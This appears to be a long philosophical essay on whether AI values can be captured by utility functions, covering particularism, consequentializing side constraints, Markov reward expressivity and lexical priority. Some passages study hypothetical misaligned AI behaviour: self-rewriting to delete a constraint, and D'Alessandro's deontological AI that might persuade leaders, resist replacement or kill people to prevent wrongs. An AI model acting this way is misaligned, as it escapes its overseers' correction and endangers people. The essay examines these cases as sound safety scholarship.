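Spizzirri attributes the trap to closure, the point at which an account of values stops responding to the process it governs. He says retraining on new feedback only gives the system a more recent snapshot of values. He hopes for systems whose values keep forming through interaction, but leaves open whether anyone can build them. Such systems would help with values that change but not much with values that conflict, because a system that is still revising its idea of safety has to decide today whether to remove a post.

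### Accepting, hedging or learning

One reply to Eckersley's cycle is to give up one of the conditions that produce it. Michael Huemer defended the Repugnant Conclusion in 2008, and if he is right, we can still rank populations by total welfare, and our intuition about quality was mistaken. Eckersley doesn't try to refute this, but he thinks it would be irresponsible to build any one answer into an AI system while there is so much uncertainty and so little political agreement. This is a good reason not to let a few engineers decide for everyone, but avoiding an explicit choice isn't neutral. Britain's National Health Service already compares treatments by the years of life they add, adjusted for quality, and Eckersley says the theorems apply to that measure too.

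Treating the conflict as uncertainty also has drawbacks. When an agent has no ranking between two options, it could do nothing, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, but Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal. Probabilities make it easier to act, but an agent that averages the possible utility functions, as in Dewey's proposal, has one complete ranking again and so violates one of the conditions outright. Eckersley suggests taking the option most likely to be best only if it leads by some margin, and otherwise asking for supervision. If no one can supervise, the agent could choose at random among the options with reasonable support. It will still violate the conditions sometimes, but it won't always sacrifice the same value. He also conjectures, without proof, that powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not try to disempower others unless those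 others threaten a wide range of objectives.

The most popular reply among engineers is to let a system learn the trade-offs from people, case by case. Eckersley objects that people's judgments will contain the same cycle. Suppose raters see the four pairs of populations separately and choose according to the relevant condition 90% of the time. As with the cycle of three answers, a Bradley–Terry model gives every population the same score. It therefore rates a thousand flourishing people and a million people whose lives are barely worth living as equally good, though no rater said this.

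Learning works better where people have fairly stable trade-offs. Bowling and colleagues describe a self-driving taxi that must balance safety, punctuality and energy use. A system could estimate from passengers' and regulators' choices roughly how many minutes they would give up for a given reduction in risk, and a nonlinear function could fit rates that change as the risk grows. Someone still has to decide whose choices count. Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026), in *Positive Alignment*, want users and communities to decide how a system weighs the goods that make up their well-being. They fear that treating well-being as a single objective to maximize would lead to paternalism. Their approach suits decisions about a person's own life better than decisions about a hospital's budget, where one patient's trade-off affects another's care.

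Vamplew and colleagues would keep the objectives separate even after a system has learned how to trade them off, so that people can see which trade-off caused a bad result and adjust it. They imagine a parrot loose in an automated factory whose control system has never had to weigh an animal's safety against production. If the system can't reach a person, it may shut down safely. If the parrot flies straight into the production line, the system has to act at once and report what it did, and people then review whether that is what they would have wanted. Their judgment would settle how to treat parrots on that line, but the system would still have to work out how far it applies to a rat, or to a line that makes medicine.

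## Reasons that change with context: the particularist objection

A system that applies a ruling about parrots to rats must assume that what mattered in the first case matters in the same way in the second. Particularists say that it may not, and conclude that morality needs no general principles. If they are right, nobody can build a utility function by listing the morally relevant features and giving each a fixed weight.

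### Ross's prima facie duties

Particularism developed partly in response to W. D. Ross's account of prima facie duties. In 1930, Ross proposed reading "Don't break promises" to mean that breaking a promise always counts against an act, though other considerations can count more. His list of duties also includes being just, showing gratitude and avoiding harm. On a stricter reading, every act of breaking a promise is wrong. But suppose a man on his way to a promised lunch comes across a car accident, and the victim needs his help. If abandoning an injured person is also always wrong, he can't avoid doing wrong, so we have to reject at least one of the two rules.

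According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016), Ross saw little use in looking for exceptionless rules about whether an act is right or wrong overall. In terms of a utility function, his duties determine whether each feature raises or lowers an act's score, but a person must judge by how much.

### Reasons that switch sides

Jonathan Dancy, the best-known particularist, thinks we have no reason to expect even this much regularity. He explains his view, holism about reasons, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, starting with reasons for belief. If something looks red to you, you normally have a reason to believe that it is red. But if you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, the same appearance is a reason to believe that it is blue, and no longer any reason, even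 an outweighed one, to believe that it is red.

Dancy thinks reasons for action work the same way. The fact that something is illegal is usually a reason not to do it, but it can be a reason to do it for someone protesting a law that intrudes on private life. If a robber makes you promise at knifepoint to bring him money tomorrow, you may have no reason at all to bring it. Pleasure usually makes a situation better, but a sadist's pleasure in his victim's pain seems to make it worse.

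One reply is to write the exceptions into the principle, so that the reason becomes "I promised, nobody threatened me, and what I promised isn't immoral". Dancy answers that the list has no obvious end, and that the additions are not themselves reasons. If I promised to help you move house, my promise is a reason to turn up. The absence of threats is what Dancy calls an enabling condition, because my promise would not have been a reason without it, but it is not a further reason to turn up.

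Another reply is that the features whose moral effect changes with context are superficial, and that a few basic ones always count the same way. Crisp (2007), in *Ethics without reasons?*, objects that none of the reasons in Dancy's examples are ultimate. He finds it hard to believe that causing suffering to a non-rational being could ever fail to count against an act. Dancy has an apparent counterexample, which Nate Jackson (2016) discusses in *Moral Particularism and the Role of Imaginary Cases*. A father hurts his daughter by taking a pin out of her heel, and Dancy holds that her pain doesn't count against doing it. Yet a painless method would have been better, and the simplest explanation is that her pain does count against removing the pin but the benefit outweighs it.

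So Dancy has not shown that every feature can count for an action in one context and against it in another. But the examples suggest that promises, consent, legality and pleasure can, and these are the kind of features a designer would list in a utility function. Even this weaker holism is therefore a problem for the designer.

### The additive fallacy

A utility function that adds up weighted features has the form

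U = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Fixed weights already ruled out the council's mixed plan. Holism adds that a weight may need to change from positive to negative.

Moral philosophers often make the same assumption without writing down a formula. Brown (2020), in *The Significance of Value Additivity*, gives the example of James Rachels, who in 1975 compared two men who each set out to drown a young cousin. One does it, and the other finds his cousin already drowning and watches him die. The two seem equally bad, and Rachels concluded that the difference between killing and letting die cannot matter in euthanasia either. This follows only if the difference must matter equally in every case. It could matter a great deal to what a doctor may do even if it doesn't matter between two men who both want their cousin dead. Shelly Kagan named this mistake in *The additive fallacy* (1988).

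The sadist example shows the problem in numbers. Let P be 1 if an onlooker feels pleasure and 0 otherwise, and let S be 1 if someone else is suffering and 0 otherwise. The values in the second column are illustrative.

| Scene | Our judgment | 2P − 5S | 2P − 5S − 4PS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither pleasure nor suffering | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone enjoys a concert | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Someone gets hurt | −5 | −5 | −5 |
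| Someone enjoys watching a person get hurt | −7 | −3 | −7 |

The weighted sum implies that a beating is less bad if somebody enjoys it. Changing the weights doesn't help, because pleasure has to add 2 at the concert and subtract 2 at the beating. Adding the term −4PS, which statisticians call an interaction, fixes this because it applies only when both features are present. The repaired function treats pleasure as good unless it is pleasure in suffering. The generalists Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge point out that a principle can incorporate holism about pleasure, as this one does.

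But the repaired function gives the wrong result for a boxing match. The boxers are in pain and the crowd is enjoying it, but many people think the boxers' consent makes the enjoyment innocent again. We can add consent as a third feature, with its own interactions. But if one boxer agreed only because he owed the promoter money, his consent may not make the enjoyment innocent, and the function needs another repair. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* notes, exceptions to exceptions are not unusual. A full particularist expects no finite list of repairs to be enough.

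Selim Berker argues that this position undermines itself. He asks what it means to say that something "counts in favor" of an act if no finite rule takes us from the reasons in a case to the verdict. We could say that the sadist's pleasure counted for −2 only because we had a function for calculating what would change without it.

Brown defends additivity differently. He considers the view, taken from Kant, that happiness is good in a virtuous person and bad in a vicious one. A sum can respect this view if "happy if virtuous" and "happy if vicious" are separate items with their own values. Brown concludes that additivity puts almost no limits on how we value whole situations, provided we choose the parts to fit those values. The weighted sum's substantive assumption is therefore that we can list the items before judging the cases.

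### Describing outcomes completely

A defender of utility functions can give up the list of features and assign a number to each completely described outcome. Nearly everyone in this debate accepts that two cases can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way. So even if Dancy is right about every case, some function from complete descriptions to verdicts matches all his judgments.

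Such a function can't predict the value of a new case by itself, though. Ten yes-or-no features give 1,024 possible cases, and a function with a constant, a term for each feature and a term for every interaction has 1,024 coefficients. Even if we know the correct values of 1,023 cases, one coefficient is still free, so the last case can have any value. To predict it we need a further assumption, such as that most interactions are zero or that similar cases have similar values, and a particularist can dispute any such assumption. Real outcomes have far more than ten features, and many, like the color of the promiser's shoes, almost never matter. Both sides agree that a function of this kind is not a moral principle, because it contains irrelevant details and doesn't explain why any act is wrong.

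### Could anyone learn a morality without patterns?

Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, accept that added facts can reverse a verdict more than once. We learn that someone broke a promise and judge the act wrong. Then we learn that it saved a life, and judge it right. Then we learn that it cost many more lives, and go back to our first judgment. They doubt that anyone could learn to judge like this if there were no pattern to learn:

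1. We learned to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples.
2. We can apply these words to cases we have never met.
3. The best explanation is that the examples share a pattern we picked up, even if it is enormously complex and we can't state it.

*Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) collects answers on the particularists' behalf. Jay Garfield argued that creatures with our limited minds could learn a pattern only if it was short and clear, and nobody has produced one even for the word "game". Eleanor Rosch's experiments suggest that we learn concepts from typical examples, since people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than to recognize a robin as one. John Horty explains competence by defaults, such as "birds fly", which we withdraw when we hear that the bird is a penguin.

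Rosch's and Horty's accounts show how we could learn a concept whose instances have no property in common. But resemblance to a robin and a default with its exceptions are both kinds of pattern, and a function can represent either. So these accounts give little support to the stronger claim that no finite account of morality is possible.

John McDowell's view gives particularists more support. On his view, the acts we call cruel or pious may be united by how we respond to them, which we learn by sharing a form of life. Tsu imagines a foreigner who repeatedly watches an elderly Chinese man in colorful clothes dance for his aged parents. The foreigner can see what the performances have in common without understanding why the locals call them filial piety. If McDowell is right, a machine can't learn "pious" by studying the acts alone, because it also has to model the people who use the word.

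McKeever and Ridge think that a person who could judge reliably in every new situation would need an implicit grasp of exceptionless principles. Critics reply that nobody is that wise, and that moral skill can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. If the critics are right, our ability to learn moral judgment shows only that there are patterns in familiar situations. A learned utility function could then be accurate in those situations but wrong elsewhere.

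### What machine ethicists built

Michael Anderson, Susan Anderson and Chris Armen built a program, MedEthEx, that learned how to settle conflicts between duties like Ross's. It handled one medical dilemma, in which a patient refuses a recommended treatment and a health worker must either accept the refusal or try again to change the patient's mind. Each option had scores for how far it satisfied or violated the duties to benefit the patient, avoid harm and respect autonomy. The program derived a rule from a handful of cases with agreed answers, and the rule also covered other combinations of scores. Under this rule, the worker should try again if the patient's decision isn't fully autonomous and accepting it would either harm the patient or deprive them of a great deal of benefit.

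In this rule, harm is a reason to try again only when the patient's autonomy is impaired. The program therefore found an interaction between harm and autonomy and expressed it in a short rule. But its designers had already chosen the three duties and scored the options, and particularists think those steps require most of the moral judgment. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) makes a similar point about systems that apply weights learned in earlier contexts. If deliberation changes our understanding of a case, the old weights no longer apply, and the system may have misrepresented what it was scoring.

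Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on cases, without supplying duties. The networks learned to classify acts as permissible or impermissible from short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with motives and consequences. They could also classify cases outside their training set. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might show how someone could judge cases without principles, but Guarini used his networks to question this in *Particularism, Analogy, and Moral Cognition* (2010). Arguments by analogy depend on how similar two cases are, and he thinks that when we try to say how they are similar, we end up stating general standards of limited length.

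A trained network's success weakens Garfield's objection, because a network can learn a pattern that nobody has stated and that may be neither short nor clear. That success can't show that morality has no finite pattern, because the network is itself a finite function.

### Learning without a list of features

Language models learn from vast amounts of text in which nobody has marked the morally relevant features. The reward models used in RLHF are also neural networks and can represent interactions that no designer thought of, so a developer doesn't commit the additive fallacy just by training with a single number. That number could be sensitive to context in the way Dancy describes, but also to morally irrelevant features.

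Particularists such as Dancy agree with generalists that if we judge two cases differently, there must be some relevant difference between them. Both can therefore test a judgment by changing only the wording, which shouldn't change the verdict.

In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) tested nine frontier models acting as agents in three scenarios. In the first, a monitoring agent detects a chemical leak after its operator has told it to wait for legal review. In the second, a support agent can sell an upgrade to a confused elderly customer who has already turned it down. The third concerns a question about a financial company's data policy. Each scenario came in five wordings and five levels of severity, and each model faced all 25 combinations 100 times. Rewording alone changed how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points at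 a single level of severity. None of the models was coherent across all three scenarios, and success on one didn't predict success on another.

A gap of 99 points is too large to be explained by random variation between runs, but it is the largest shift they found. Three scenarios with one yes-or-no decision each are also a narrow basis for their suggestion that alignment can't yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Still, the result counts against treating a model's changing verdicts as a sign of moral discernment.

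Their second test is harder to reconcile with particularism. It allows a model to change its decision at most once as the severity rises, but the verdict on the broken promise reasonably reversed twice. Libert and colleagues avoid this problem by varying only one quantity at a time, such as the size of the spill. A strict holist could still ask why more of the same quantity must always count the same way, though it is hard to see why a larger spill would make stopping it less urgent.

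The rewording test also relies on moral judgment, because someone has to decide which changes in wording make no moral difference. Changing the punctuation is clearly safe, but saying that the customer "hesitated" about the upgrade instead of "declined" it is not.

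## Side constraints and the attempt to write them as utilities

Particularists doubt that any moral rule holds in every case. Many other people think at least a few rules do, or nearly do, and that these rules limit what we may do to get good results. Suppose a gang will kill five hostages unless a bystander kills an innocent sixth person. Many people think she must refuse, even though five people will then be killed instead of one.

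In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick accounted for such judgments by distinguishing constraints from goals. If the bystander's goal is to minimize killings, she should kill the sixth person, but if the ban on killing is a side constraint, she may not kill anyone herself, even to prevent more killings by others. Nozick called the goal version a "utilitarianism of rights", because it minimizes total rights violations instead of maximizing total happiness.

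A utility function that subtracts 1 for every killing, whoever commits it, scores killing at −1 and refusing at −5, so by this function the bystander should kill. A heavier penalty doesn't change the ranking, since at 1,000 points per killing the scores are −1,000 and −5,000. The size of the penalty matters when the alternative to killing is losing money, but here the alternative is more killings, which carry the same penalty.

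### Rewriting the outcomes

The usual reply is to change what the function counts. In 1993, the philosopher James Dreier described a general method for doing this, which treats every feature of an act that a moral theory considers relevant as part of the outcome. If the theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise counts as a bad outcome. Philosophers call this consequentializing, because it redescribes the theory as one that tells agents to bring about the best outcome. Dreier wanted to spare defenders of ordinary morality from the paradoxical-sounding claim that we must sometimes do less good than we could. Douglas Portmore later argued for something close to the claim that the method works for every moral theory.

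For the bystander, it takes three steps.

1. **Put in the act.** The outcome includes the fact that someone killed, and not only that someone died. This gives the function we started with, which ranks killing higher.
2. **Put in the agent.** A killing that the bystander commits now costs 10, and anyone else's costs 1. Killing scores −10 and refusing −5, so she should refuse.
3. **Put in the time.** Suppose she planted a bomb this morning that will kill five people tonight, and she can disarm it only by killing an innocent watchman. All of these would be her own killings, so the function from step 2 favors killing him, by −10 to −50. If we think that she may not, we can charge 10 only for a killing she commits by her present act, and 1 for every other killing, including those her bomb will cause.

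| What the function penalizes | Gang: kill or refuse | Bomb: kill or refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Every killing, at 1 | −1 or −5 | −1 or −5 |
| Her own killings at 10, others' at 1 | −10 or −5 | −10 or −50 |
| Killings by her present act at 10, all others at 1 | −10 or −5 | −10 or −5 |

The function in the last row forbids killing in both cases, but would allow it if the gang had eleven hostages. Many deontologists (philosophers who think that the rightness of an act doesn't depend only on its results) accept a threshold like this. For those who don't, Dreier gives the forbidden act a negative weight that nothing else can outweigh, which conflicts with continuity.

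The scores now depend on who is choosing and when. The outcome in which the bystander kills the sixth person is worth −10 from her position and −1 from anyone else's. Philosophers call this kind of value agent-relative.

Making value relative to time has an odd result. Suppose the bystander learns tonight that the gang will make its demand tomorrow. Neither choice involves her killing anyone tonight, so, judged from tonight, her killing someone tomorrow scores −1 and her refusing scores −5. She should therefore hope tonight that she will give in tomorrow. A person can do little to act on that hope, but an AI system that could rewrite its own software, like those Omohundro described, would have a reason to delete the constraint before it applied. A designer could also penalize the rewriting, but would have to anticipate it.

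### Which theories resist

In *Consequentialize This* (2011), Campbell Brown, who defended additivity, asks whether every moral theory can be consequentialized. He makes the test as easy as he can. It requires only that some complete ranking of possible worlds put a theory's right acts, and no others, at the top in every choice, and that only one ranking fit. Even so, he proves that a theory passes only if it meets three conditions.

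If one shared ranking of outcomes determined what everyone ought to do, then everyone who faced the same options would have the same right choices. Side constraints violate this condition. Suppose the options are a world in which I violate a right and you don't, and a world in which you violate one and I don't. I ought to choose the second and you ought to choose the first, so no ranking that we share gives both answers.

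A defender can say that we share a goal in the way two runners share the goal of winning, though a different outcome would fulfill it for each. Brown represents such a shared goal by ranking pairs, each made up of a world and a person. But nobody's choices depend on how "this world, for me" compares with "that world, for you", so if one such ranking fits the theory, many do. He concludes that constraints are incompatible with a single good that we all ought to maximize.

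An engineer who needs a utility function for only one system may not mind if it is agent-relative. With two copies of the system, however, agent-relative values can be self-defeating. Suppose each copy can save the other from breaking two promises by breaking one of its own, and each loses 10 for every promise it breaks and 1 for every promise the other breaks. Each scores higher by refusing, whatever the other does. But if both refuse, they break four promises and each scores −22, whereas if both help, they break two and each scores −11.

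Some philosophers deny that constraints need agent-relative value. Howard, in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View*, argues against Brown and Portmore that constraints are consistent with agent-neutral value. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that deontology has agent-neutral versions.

Brown's next condition is that every choice includes at least one right option. Suppose breaking a promise is always wrong, and a woman has promised to be in two places at noon. Whatever she does is wrong, but any ranking of her options leaves at least one that no other beats. Brown argues that such an option is one of the best, and so permissible, even if the ranking is incomplete and the option isn't at least as good as every other. If he promises to show a visitor one of the most impressive sights in Britain and takes her to Salisbury Cathedral, she can't complain on learning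 that the cathedral and Stonehenge are incommensurable, because nothing in Britain is more impressive than the cathedral.

The remaining condition is that if one option is right and another wrong in the same choice, the wrong one is never right in any other choice that includes both. A theory on which an act is right if it produces at least 80% of the best available total well-being violates this condition. With options worth 120, 100 and 80, the cutoff is 96, so the option worth 80 is wrong. If we replace the option worth 120 with one worth 60, the cutoff falls to 80 and the option worth 80 becomes right. The option worth 100 is available and right in both cases, so no fixed ranking of outcomes produces these verdicts.

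Brown considers the failures good news for consequentialism, because a theory that could absorb every rival would have no content. He also offers consequentialism's opponents a better answer to Dreier's paradox. They can deny that there is such a thing as the good in Brown's sense, so they don't have to say that we should sometimes do less than the most good.

He simplifies by assuming that every act has one definite outcome. Oddie and Milne (1991), in *Act and value*, had already studied whether moral theories can be represented in terms of expected value, which matters because most real acts might or might not break a constraint.

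### The same verdicts for different reasons

Brown considers the worry that a consequentialist theory matching Nozick's verdicts still isn't Nozick's theory, just as a painter hired to paint a red house blue hasn't done so by building a blue replica next door. He replies by defining "the good" as whatever ought to be maximized, much as chemists once used "phlogiston" for whatever substance burning releases. A theory then counts as consequentialist if its verdicts fit exactly one ranking, but Brown deliberately makes no claim about why acts are right.

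Critics think this omission is serious. The bystander refuses because the sixth person has a right that she not kill him. In the rewritten version, she refuses because outcomes in which she kills rank low for her, which makes it seem as if she mainly wants to avoid being a killer. The penalty of 10 also explains nothing, since we chose it to produce the verdict we already had.

If the function already covered every case, engineers could get the right behavior and leave the reasons to philosophers, as a defender might propose. But suppose a function penalizes an assistant whenever it breaks a promise, and a customer who was promised a call on Friday says she no longer needs it. Someone who knew that the promise mattered because she was relying on it would see that the assistant needn't call. The function would still penalize the assistant for not calling until someone added "unless released".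 Such a list of exceptions has no obvious end, as Dancy said, but someone who knows the reasons can handle many exceptions that nobody has listed.

### Promise keeping in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning adds a more technical difficulty, because whether an act breaks a promise depends on what happened earlier, but a Markov reward depends only on the latest step.

On Monday, a household robot can promise to walk the dog on Friday, or say nothing. On Friday, it can walk the dog or do the laundry. It should walk the dog if it promised to, and otherwise do the laundry, which is more useful. Suppose Friday's state doesn't include what the robot said on Monday, and let w be the reward for walking the dog and l the reward for doing the laundry. No values of w and l produce the right behavior in both cases, because w must be greater than l for the robot to keep its promise, but less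 than l for it to do the laundry when it made no promise.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* proves that no Markov reward can express a task of the same form, in which an agent must choose different actions in two states. Any Markov reward that makes both acceptable behaviors optimal also makes the unacceptable ones optimal. Another such task is to always move in the same direction across a grid, whichever direction that is. The paper proves that inexpressible tasks exist whether tasks are defined as a set of acceptable behaviors, a ranking of behaviors, or a ranking of the histories they produce.

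The same researchers tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable behaviors in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checking whether any reward could express them. In nearly every setting, some tasks could not be expressed by any reward, and the share of such tasks grew as the acceptable behaviors became less alike. The researchers give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists. They also prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward that works in all of them. A designer might therefore find one reward for promise keeping in a warehouse and another in a hospital, but no single reward for a robot that works in both.

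Promise keeping breaks the fifth axiom of Bowling and colleagues, as the council's product of housing and green space does, because a promise on Monday reverses the preference between the two Fridays. One remedy, again, is to add information to the state. If Friday's state includes whether the robot promised to walk the dog, the reward for walking can be 1 with a promise and −1 without one. But the designer must then add every other morally relevant part of the past, such as debts, consent, apologies and who caused the danger. Bowling and colleagues also allow the reward to depend on what the designer observes, which can be more than the agent does. An owner who remembers Monday could then reward the robot correctly, but a robot with no record of its promise still couldn't tell on Friday which reward to expect.

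This limit matters less for today's language models, because a reward model can score an answer based on the whole conversation. The score can reflect a promise made earlier in the same chat, but it may not reflect one made last week.

Another remedy is to use several reward signals. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) proves that suitable signals can always characterize a set of acceptable behaviors, provided the behaviors involve no randomness. Suppose one signal gives the robot 1 for promising and −1 for walking the dog, and a second gives the reverse. If the robot has to keep both totals at zero or above, it must either promise and walk the dog or do neither. Neither signal depends on the past, but the robot is now keeping totals within limits instead of maximizing one sum, and such goals can violate independence and continuity.

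*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* also describes a task that requires preferring one of two behaviors that differ only in a state the agent never reaches, so no reward can rank one above the other. Bowling and colleagues reply that this is not a real task, because a preference between behaviors with identical results is not a preference about outcomes. A deontologist might care about the difference, since a friend who would betray us under pressure is not loyal just because the pressure never comes. An alignment researcher might care too, because a deployed system can end up in states it never reached in training.

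Even with a complete record of promises, reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Suppose each broken promise carries a penalty of 10, and a delivery robot has to break one promise today to avoid breaking five tomorrow. It should break the one, because breaking five would bring a penalty of 50. Discounting tomorrow's rewards by a tenth lowers the 50 to 45, which doesn't change the decision. The penalty gives the robot the goal of breaking as few promises as possible over its lifetime, just as the function in the second row of the table gave the bystander the goal of killing as few people as possible. Whether this is a mistake is controversial, because several deontologists think we should violate a few rights to keep ourselves from violating more later.

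### Writing duties down directly

A designer could try to use duties directly instead of translating them into rewards. In *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) propose using ethical principles to determine what must be true for an act to be permissible, then using observation and machine learning to determine whether it is true. They state the principles in quantified modal logic, which can express claims about what is possible and necessary. The three principles are generalization, utility maximization and respect for autonomy.

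Generalization, in the tradition of Kant, roughly requires that one could still act on one's reasons if everyone with the same reasons acted the same way. Suppose a sales assistant knows that delivery by Friday is impossible but considers promising it to close the sale. The test is whether customers would still believe such promises if every seller in this position made them. That is a factual question, and a system could answer it from data about how customers react to being misled. If customers would stop believing the promises, generalization rules out making this one, however much the sale is worth.

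Kim and colleagues want this division of labor because, like Spizzirri, they think that learning values purely by observation derives an "ought" from an "is". Their example is a robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians to keep to the right. They suggest it could have learned to jostle people if it had been trained on a crowded New York street. We could train it on better pedestrians, but then its ethics would come from our own principles, not the observations. The objection is weaker against learning from human feedback, because raters usually apply a standard such as honesty, which already contains an "ought".

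Their proposal avoids having to choose penalties, but its verdicts depend on how the system describes its reasons. If the assistant's reason is "to close a sale with a customer who will never find out", customers might go on trusting sellers even if everyone with that reason acted on it. Someone has to decide that the detail about never finding out doesn't belong in the description, which requires the kind of moral judgment that particularists say no rule can replace.

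### Would a deontological AI be safe?

D'Alessandro (2024), in *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, argues that an AI successfully designed to follow duties would not necessarily be safe, even though it might seem safer than any maximizer because a ban on harming people is what we want from a powerful system. He focuses on moderate deontology, which many philosophers now prefer to absolute rules. On this view, reasons against causing harm are much stronger than reasons to provide a benefit of the same size, so killing one person to save one other is wrong but killing one to save a million may not be.

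His main example is a version of anti-natalism, the view that having children is wrong:

1. Having a child causes someone to exist who will feel both pain and pleasure.
2. Causing pain is a harm, and causing pleasure is a benefit.
3. A harmful act is wrong unless its benefits are dramatically greater than its harms.
4. The expected benefits of a life to the person who lives it are not dramatically greater than the harms.
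5. So having children is wrong.

Suppose harms count ten times as much as benefits, and a life contains 500 units of pleasure and 100 of pain. The pain then counts as 1,000 against 500 for the pleasure, so creating this life is wrong, although it contains five times as much pleasure as pain. D'Alessandro also discusses Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill's argument that similar premises require us to do almost nothing. Even driving to the shops can slightly change when other people conceive their children, and so who will exist and suffer, whereas staying at home only allows suffering that would have happened anyway.

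An AI that accepted these arguments might simply refuse to help with anything that leads to more people. If its constraints are agent-relative, it would not kill people to stop them from having children, because it would not be the one having them. But D'Alessandro thinks it could still be dangerous. If it expected humans to use it to settle other galaxies, it would foresee helping to create perhaps 10²³ people. If it aimed to minimize its own wrongs over time, like the delivery robot, it would readily disable or kill the 10¹⁰ people alive now to avoid that far larger number of wrongs.

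Limiting the constraint to present acts would rule out the killing, but an AI might still think it better, other things being equal, for fewer people to do wrong. It could pursue this by permissible means. Rational persuasion is permissible on almost any view, and a highly persuasive AI might need to convince only a few leaders.

D'Alessandro answers several objections. He argues that operators would probably replace a system that kept refusing requests or switched itself off, and might build the next one so that it couldn't do either. One objection is that a successor's acts are not the system's own. He replies that someone who expected brain surgery to turn him into a murderer would feel responsible for preventing the murders. Another is that manipulating people is wrong, and he replies that no clear line separates manipulation from skillful argument. He accepts one reply to the paralysis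 argument, Charlotte Unruh's view that the special reason against doing harm doesn't apply when an act doesn't raise anyone's prior risk of being harmed.

Other kinds of deontology have their own problems. Some theories forbid imposing serious harm on people without their consent, which could rule out having children, since nobody can consent to being born. John Taurek denied that the number of victims matters, and some of his followers would choose whom to save by a coin toss weighted by the size of each group. If the choice were between human extinction and the death of half the population, they would accept a one-in-three chance of extinction.

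D'Alessandro's argument works best against a system that is certain of one moral theory and acts on whatever it implies. He says that most people who discovered that their moral theory condoned human extinction would give up the theory, but he thinks we can't count on an AI to do the same. That worry is reasonable for a system that reasons from explicit axioms, but a model trained on human judgments would have seen people reject such conclusions many times, and might reject them too. Commenters on an earlier draft raised the opposite worry, that a powerful AI would exploit loopholes in its rules. D'Alessandro agreed, and added that the wording of the rules alone doesn't determine how a deontological agent acts.

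He considers some repairs. Counting harms only twice as heavily as benefits would make the life in the example permissible, by 500 to 200, but the closer the two weights get, the more the theory resembles consequentialism. Adding safety rules that override everything else could leave the system with duties it can't fulfill together, and raises the question of how to treat acts that carry only a small risk of harm.

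The most promising candidate he mentions is libertarian deontology, which goes back to Nozick. It forbids using or interfering with people without their consent, and it is less clear that creating a child does either. When readers suggested building AI that respects people's "boundaries", D'Alessandro pointed them to this tradition. It has well-known gaps. An AI that never interferes with anyone might do nothing about a hobbyist building a deadly virus, or a company that has bought all of a vital resource and refuses to sell it.

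## Absolute priorities and the continuity axiom

Deontologists who think the bystander may not kill the sixth person, no matter how many hostages the gang is holding, need a penalty for killing that nothing can outweigh. With any finite penalty, even a small chance of killing someone counts as a finite loss, which a large enough benefit could outweigh.

Suppose an act guarantees a gain of 1 unit and has a probability q of causing a death. If a death has a utility of −10 million, the act's expected utility is 1 − 10,000,000 × q, so an agent who maximizes expected utility accepts it whenever q is below one in ten million. An agent who gives lexical priority to avoiding deaths refuses the act whenever q is positive, because she holds that no gain, however large, makes up for a death.

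Her preferences violate continuity. She ranks the gain above no change, and no change above a death. Continuity requires some lottery between the gain and the death to be exactly as good as no change. But she considers every lottery with any chance of the death worse than no change, and the certain gain better.

Philosophers have given this kind of priority to goods as well as to prohibitions. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, cites both Elizabeth Anscombe, who held that it is always wrong to knowingly punish an innocent person, and John Stuart Mill, who on the standard reading ranked intellectual pleasures above any quantity of sensory ones. Parfit suggested that no quantity of lesser goods could make up for losing one of the best things in life, such as Mozart's music. He hoped this would avoid the Repugnant Conclusion, because a vast population without the best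 things could then never outrank a smaller one that had them.

### Infinite penalties and lists of numbers

The simplest way to make a penalty impossible to outweigh is to make it infinite. Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, illustrates the problem with this approach using the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Any of three medicines will cure the patient, but each may trigger a fatal reaction, with a chance of 20% for the first, 1% for the second and about one in ten million for the third. The doctor should obviously give the third. But an infinite penalty multiplied by any nonzero probability is still infinite, so all three medicines have an expected utility of minus infinity. On this theory, they are equally good and the doctor may give any of them.

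Lexicographic utility avoids this by giving each outcome a list of numbers rather than one. We compare two lists by their first entries, and look at the second entries only if the first are equal, as a dictionary orders words by first letter and then by second. Melvin Hausner showed in the 1950s that such lists can represent preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence but not continuity.

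In Smith's version, a death has the utility ⟨−1, 0⟩ and a mild headache ⟨0, −1⟩. A million headaches then score ⟨0, −1,000,000⟩, which ranks above one death because 0 is greater than −1. To evaluate a risky act, we average each entry separately. The three medicines score ⟨−0.2, 0⟩, ⟨−0.01, 0⟩ and ⟨−0.0000001, 0⟩, so the doctor has to give the third. Headaches count only when the options are equal with respect to deaths, so a death no longer has to be infinitely worse than a headache on any one scale.

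### Almost every act carries some risk

Suppose a friend has a headache and the pharmacy is a short drive away. If the drive has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone, it scores ⟨−0.0000001, 0⟩, and letting the friend suffer scores ⟨0, −1⟩. So the driver must stay at home, even if a thousand friends have headaches. Staying at home probably carries some tiny risk to others too, so two options will almost never have equal first entries. An agent with these utilities would spend its life reducing the chance that it kills someone, and headaches would almost never affect what it does.

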